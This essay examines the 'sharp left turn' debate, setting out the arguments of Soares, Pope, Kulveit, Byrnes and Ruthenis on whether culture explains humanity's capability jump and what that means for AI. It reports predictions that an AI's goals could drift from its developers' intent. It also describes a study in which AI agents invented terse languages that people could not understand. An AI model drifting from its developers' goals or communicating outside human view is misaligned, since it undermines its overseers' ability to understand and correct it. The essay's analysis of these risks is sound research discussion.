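In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares called the predicted jump a "sharp left turn". He expects an AI to become good at some point at subjects far from anything in its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time, meaning that its goals will no longer match those its developers intended.

Soares draws both halves of the prediction from human evolution. People reached the Moon although natural selection had never selected for skill at rocket engineering. With machines, they far outdid every other animal in airspeed, altitude and the weight they could carry. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many surviving descendants, but it did so through hunger, sexual desire and other instincts. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their goal, and they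 invented condoms to prevent it.

He thinks AI training will go the same way, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, while nothing pulls a system's goals toward its developers' goals as strongly. An AI would not have to redesign itself for this to happen, just as humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar forecast in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why minds that evolved for foraging could also work out how to reach the Moon. He describes a 50,000-year human takeoff, with farming after about 40,000 years and contraception and most other advanced technology in a burst near the end. That timetable probably starts too late. People wore shell beads 142,000 years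 ago, and their ancestors' stone tools seem to have depended on inherited knowledge long before that. The burst near the end did happen, but accumulated culture explains it best.

Soares mentions people who object that humans may have won simply by inventing culture, and that nothing inside an existing culture could repeat the feat. He chose not to argue the point.

### Chollet's civilization and Yudkowsky's brains

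In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used culture to argue against a sudden jump. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

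Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, mathematics and science. "Our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves," he wrote. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world either. Chollet concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a clever person does, and that civilization as a whole would keep improving AI at a roughly steady pace.

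Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans, since even the cleverest chimpanzees build no rockets. He argued that differences between people are a poor guide to what better brains could do, because all people share one basic design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, so a genius is unlikely to have complex mental machinery that other people lack. He also denied that isolated children show how much intelligence comes from culture. The visual part of the brain develops poorly without light, yet people probably inherit much of its structure.

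He also cited the recent example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go by playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and had become far better than any person. So a machine can do without accumulated human knowledge in at least one field. But few other fields have fixed rules and exact results, as Go does. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online. This shows how badly groups can combine their thinking, but not what a brain can do without culture, because Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

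Yudkowsky was right that Chollet's evidence does not establish a limit on what better brains could do, but it does show that a brain achieves little without inherited knowledge. Chollet's main mistake was to assume that an AI would have to acquire that knowledge about as slowly as a person does. Yudkowsky asked, "It can't eat the Internet?", and language models have since more or less done so through pretraining on its text.

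### What models can learn from text

A model in pretraining only has to predict the next piece of text, but to do this well it must learn a good deal about what the text describes. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a language is a store of discoveries. For instance, very few people could invent words for exact numbers, but almost anyone can learn them. People who lack such words struggle with exact quantities even when they live among people who count. A model that learns a language picks up thousands of these ready-made ideas.

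Language models may also learn ways of thinking from text, much as Heyes suggests children learn to understand other minds from conversation. Lupyan and colleagues point out that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with tasks that involve other people's thoughts. Language models start training unable to recognize what a speaker implies, and they learn to do so from text. If text does teach ways of thinking, pretraining has captured some of the skills people use to reason, as well as many of the facts they know.

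Language-model pretraining can't have captured everything. Hadza bow makers, for example, may have skills that they can't put into words. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that words reveal only the surface of human thought, so imitating text could produce a powerful system only if the system contained something intelligent enough to figure people out. Lupyan and colleagues might not see this as much of an obstacle, since they think a model must reconstruct much of what lies behind text to predict it.

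### Pope's argument

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made the fullest case that culture explains the human jump and that AI will not repeat it. He starts by observing that what most animals learn during their lives is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit genes, which natural selection changes only slightly in each generation.

Learning within a lifetime is also much faster than natural selection. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for natural selection. If people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, the next generation still receives the equivalent of about 120,000 updates. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

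Pope next assumes that this recovered learning explains the human jump. He thinks that our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, and that the improvements did not matter much until each generation could build on what the last had learned. In his view, people then began to benefit from an enormous amount of learning that had previously gone to waste, so the jump did not also require a sudden improvement in the brain.

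Pope argues that AI developers waste nothing comparable. To reproduce the human situation, they would have to let a system learn for billions of steps, delete the result, make one small change to the design and start again. Instead, they put most of their computing power into a single large training run. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all the preparation for GPT-4 combined used as much computing power as the final run.

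Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which throws away the work done on the last one. Pope answers that each leading model uses so much more computing power than its predecessor that reusing the old work would help little. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest.

Pope concludes that nobody should use human evolution to forecast how fast AI will progress. He compares it to predicting that new cars will explode because an earlier manufacturer's cars did, when that manufacturer had used landmines as hubcaps. Once we know why those cars exploded, the explosions are no evidence about cars with ordinary hubcaps.

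The figure of 100,000 is an illustration that depends on some bold assumptions. Pope treats one update in one brain as worth at least as much as a whole generation of natural selection, but nobody has measured either. The share that people pass on is also a guess. If it were one part in a million, culture would be about 1,200 times faster than genes, and at one part in a billion the two would be about equal. Pope does not need an exact figure to show that culture can change faster than genes, because it has done so over the last few thousand years.

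Earlier history is more of a problem for him. If cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago and advanced 100,000 times faster than genes, it should have produced farming sooner, but farming took more than half a million years to appear. People must have mostly learned what their parents already knew, or small groups must have kept losing what they learned. So passing knowledge between generations does not seem to have been enough by itself to produce a sudden jump.

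### Pope's exceptions

Pope does not rule out rapid progress in AI. It could happen if AI systems contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up once they contribute more than people do. It could also happen if systems look for new training data that would make them more capable. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might collect and analyze biological data much faster than human scientists can.

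Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly use billions of wasted steps. He also expects alignment methods to keep working. Methods such as training on human feedback had already carried over to new model designs with ordinary engineering, and researchers could test whether this continued. He considers the search for new data riskier, because a system that repeatedly shapes its own training could drift from human values.

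These exceptions make Pope's argument much less reassuring than it seems. Soares does not rely on AI improving itself, but many others who fear a sudden jump do, and Pope's argument about evolution does not address their reasons. The exceptions also look rather like culture. An AI that produces training data for its successor is doing something similar to a parent teaching a child. Pope partly acknowledges this similarity but denies that the effect could be as large.

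### Did other animals lack a way to pass on learning?

Kulveit mainly objects that Pope misunderstands evolution. Long before humans existed, animals had many ways to pass things on besides genes. They teach their young, let them imitate, supply them with useful microbes and change their surroundings, as beavers do by building dams. Kulveit finds it odd that animals had not already evolved to pass on more of what they learned, if they had so much to gain from it.

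He suspects that monkeys already have plenty of capacity for copying. About 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of their cortex are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. This is weak evidence, because a neuron's response to the sight of an action does not show that the monkey could learn the action by watching.

Pope replied that the other channels already carry as much as they can. Young beavers get about the same head start from their parents' dam that their parents got, whereas human culture gives each generation a bigger head start than the last. On a graph of knowledge over time, the older channels would raise the line, but only culture would make it steeper.

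That describes the difference between humans and other animals well but does not explain it. The chimpanzee experiments suggest that Kulveit is at least partly right about capacity. The chimpanzees with the peanut box learned a new technique, and those in Haun's experiments kept to a familiar method after seeing a better one. So a lack of capacity does not seem to be what stops them from accumulating improvements.

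Kulveit proposes instead that culture began a new evolutionary search. Once ideas spread to new people faster than they died out, they could vary, compete and combine much as genes do, but faster. This search led to fire, symbolic communication and ways for people to specialize and trade. To illustrate how sudden such a change could be, he imagines a world where anyone who repeats a particular 128-bit string can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. People there might have been able to pass on such a string for a million years before anyone discovered it.

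Kulveit argues that we know too little to rule out that human history was like this, though he does not claim that it was. He also argues that Pope's conclusion holds only if we understand why human capabilities jumped. If the cause was a discovery that made many others possible, AI systems could make such a discovery too.

In a later exchange, Pope said that wasted learning only had to be one necessary condition for the jump, so other causes could have contributed. His conclusion would survive this change if AI development had no large unused resource, but Kulveit thinks it has one. Somebody could explain a new idea to GPT-4, or help it derive one, and the model would lose it by the next conversation, whereas a person would remember it. Developers can recover some of what is lost by training new models on the output of old ones, but Pope's comparison of training runs mostly leaves out what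 models learn while people are using them.

Pope's title is too strong in any case. If humans had gained their abilities gradually over millions of years and had kept trying to leave as many descendants as possible, most people would see that as a reason to worry less about AI. What actually happened should therefore be a reason to worry somewhat more, unless we are certain of the cause and certain that it does not apply to AI.

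### Byrnes on judging ideas and building on them

Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has explained only part of how knowledge grows. People have to come up with ideas and pass them on, select the better ones, and keep building on those. Language models were clearly good at passing on ideas, but Byrnes argues that the models then available to the public did not combine all three to any significant degree.

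He asks readers to imagine a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. An AI can do something similar if a computer program checks its proofs. But mathematicians built their subject without such programs, because they could judge for themselves whether an idea was plausible, and they got better at judging with practice. Programs can't check a legal strategy, a business plan or a moral theory the way they can check a proof.

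Models also had trouble retaining what they worked out. A scientist who discovers a mistake remembers it, and the next textbook leaves it out. A language model could correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction did not change what it had learned in training.

Byrnes's point about judgment is related to the dispute between Pinker and supporters of the cultural view. If people mostly select ideas by their results, as learners do when they copy the archer whose arrows fly farthest, an AI could accumulate knowledge wherever it gets clear results, without much understanding. The slider experiments showed that knowledge can accumulate this way even when reasoning can't help. If people depend more on judging ideas before they try them, an AI would need good judgment too. Byrnes thinks it would, because inventing a technology or preparing for a new social problem allows far less trial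 and error than evolution had.

One objection is that people also struggle to make progress without clear tests. Moral philosophy and economics, where such tests are rare, have arguably made little progress in 50 years. Byrnes thinks this objection is partly right but overstated. In any science, he says, some researchers make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement because they have better judgment.

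If Byrnes is right, pretraining has not fully captured the source of the human jump. An AI that could do all three things in any field could keep advancing beyond what people know, just as people have advanced beyond what the ancient Egyptians knew. He expects this ability to develop more gradually than in a single training run, possibly over a couple of years.

Byrnes also has his own analogy for alignment, in which a designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago, gives them drives that lead them to reproduce successfully in Africa at the time, and comes back today. She finds people playing video games, taking hormonal birth control and using drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Their drives have not changed, but they have created options that she never considered. An AI that keeps making discoveries might surprise its developers in the same way. Developers have an advantage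 over Ev, though, because they can watch what their systems do and step in.

### Ruthenis on a jump that starts with culture

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, accepts Pope's claim that AI systems will not jump by slowly building up a culture, since developers already give them one. But he thinks this makes a different kind of jump more dangerous. In his view, the human jump required both culture and a brain with the right design, and language models still lack some design advance, especially one that would let them pursue goals effectively. The first system to get it would already have a whole civilization's knowledge and would not need thousands of years to build up its own.

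In the earlier example with invented numbers, gaining a human brain raised capability from 2 to 100 with accumulated culture already in place, but only from 1 to 2 without it. Pope takes the culture in pretraining as a reason to expect no jump. But if models still lack an important mental ability, that culture is a reason to expect a sharper jump when they gain it.

The argument therefore depends on whether anything important is missing. Jacob Cannell, who argued with Ruthenis about this, thinks not. He regards the human brain as essentially a larger primate brain, and thinks the decisive change came when language let people learn from earlier generations. In his view, AI has already been through that change and can't go through it again. Fossils and genomes don't settle this, because neither shows whether our ancestors' brains acquired new wiring as they grew larger. Even if Cannell is right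 about humans, there could be better ways to learn that no brain uses.

Language models might also gain a missing ability piece by piece. Developers are turning them into agents that write software and carry out other long tasks, and each improvement lets the models use more of what they have learned. This spreads the effect over several years, which is still very fast compared with human history.

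### What each source would imply

Pope, Byrnes and Ruthenis can all agree that culture was essential to the human jump. Their predictions differ partly because they disagree about how much the individual brain contributed, and partly because "culture" can mean either the knowledge people have accumulated or the process of accumulating it.

| If the jump came from | What pretraining has captured | Could AI still make a similar jump? |
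|---|---|---|
| The stock of knowledge | Much of the source, apart from what people never wrote down | Not by absorbing the same culture again |
| The process of accumulating knowledge | The results of the process, and descriptions of how it works | Yes, if AI systems can test, keep and build on their own discoveries |
| Individual cognition | Whatever thinking can be learned from text | Yes, if a new design or training method supplies what is missing |
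| An inseparable mixture | Part of the mixture, whose value depends on the rest | Perhaps, but human history can't show how large it would be |

Even if the jump came from the stock of knowledge, which is the most reassuring answer, that would not limit AI to a human level. Nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written. If most innovations come from luck, small improvements and combining existing ideas, as Muthukrishna and Henrich argue, a model that has absorbed many fields could find combinations that no person was in a position to notice. Its gains would slow as it used up the good combinations, unless somebody added new knowledge.

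If the jump came from the process of cumulative culture, the number of AI systems and the contact between them could matter as much as how clever each one is. Thousands of copies of a model can work at once and share what they find. But in Henrich's formula, larger groups do better because their best members are further above the average. Copies of one model probably differ less than people do, which would weaken this advantage.

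Starting to accumulate knowledge is also a much bigger change than accumulating it a little faster. Humans gained so much because no other species was accumulating knowledge on a comparable scale. AI systems that were slightly better than people at research would join a culture that already exists, so at first they might only speed up human science. They would have to be much faster, or able to work without people, to outpace that culture.

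If the jump came from individual cognition, text might still convey some of that cognition, because people write down arguments, plans and corrections as well as conclusions. If culture and cognition were inseparable causes, the share of the jump that pretraining has captured has no meaningful percentage, and forecasters would have to study AI systems themselves to learn what is missing.

### Accumulation among AI systems

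Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tried to create a ratchet effect among four small language models. In each round, the models solved problems separately and then checked one another's solutions. The system kept a solution only if every other model accepted it, and it favored clear ones. It later trained the models on the saved solutions. Each model's average score on four tests of mathematics and science rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, more than with any solitary learning method Zhuang tried.

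Zhuang also removed parts of the system one at a time. The complete group averaged 54.8 percent. Without training on the saved solutions, it averaged 45.5 percent. Without the checking, it averaged 37.8 percent, below the 41.5 percent that the models averaged before they started, apparently because they were passing mistakes on to one another.

This supports Byrnes's claim that transmission is not enough. It does not show that a group of models can go beyond what people know, because the tests used problems with known answers. The small models were catching up with much larger ones.

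In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents could invent something and pass it on. One agent could see the symptoms of an imaginary alien, and another had the instructions for treating it. Every character they sent used up time. When time was short and the agents could discuss their performance between rounds, those based on leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic developed terse languages that people could not understand.

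The researchers then replaced one of the agents with a newcomer that could see earlier messages and what the agents had done in response, but not the discussions in which they had agreed on the language. Newcomers still learned the language, partly by asking what unfamiliar terms meant. Weaker models that had failed to invent a language could learn one that stronger models had invented.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution. Like the chimpanzees with the peanut box, the weaker models learned something they had failed to invent, in this case languages. But AI agents created these languages, whereas people had worked out the chimpanzees' technique. Learning a language is only part of the ratchet effect, because later learners also have to improve what they inherit.

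### The 2026 proofs

AI has gone well beyond the human record in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The solution proves that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from that month, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

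Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

These proofs show that systems built on pretraining can do more than repeat what people have already worked out, but they don't show how much of the credit belongs to pretraining. Developers also train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. The Navier–Stokes agents searched in parallel on a very large scale, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work. Live Science also reports that credit for the Navier–Stokes solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished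 work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Computers checked both proofs. The day after the Riemann proof was released, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In mathematics, software can therefore supply much of the judgment that Byrnes thought models lacked, so success there does not show that AI could accumulate knowledge as quickly in law or politics.

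A better test of pretraining would compare systems that differ only in whether they have learned from human language. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing neural networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using versions of the tasks that do not require language. They expect the networks without language to develop the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but to struggle with analogies and understanding other minds.
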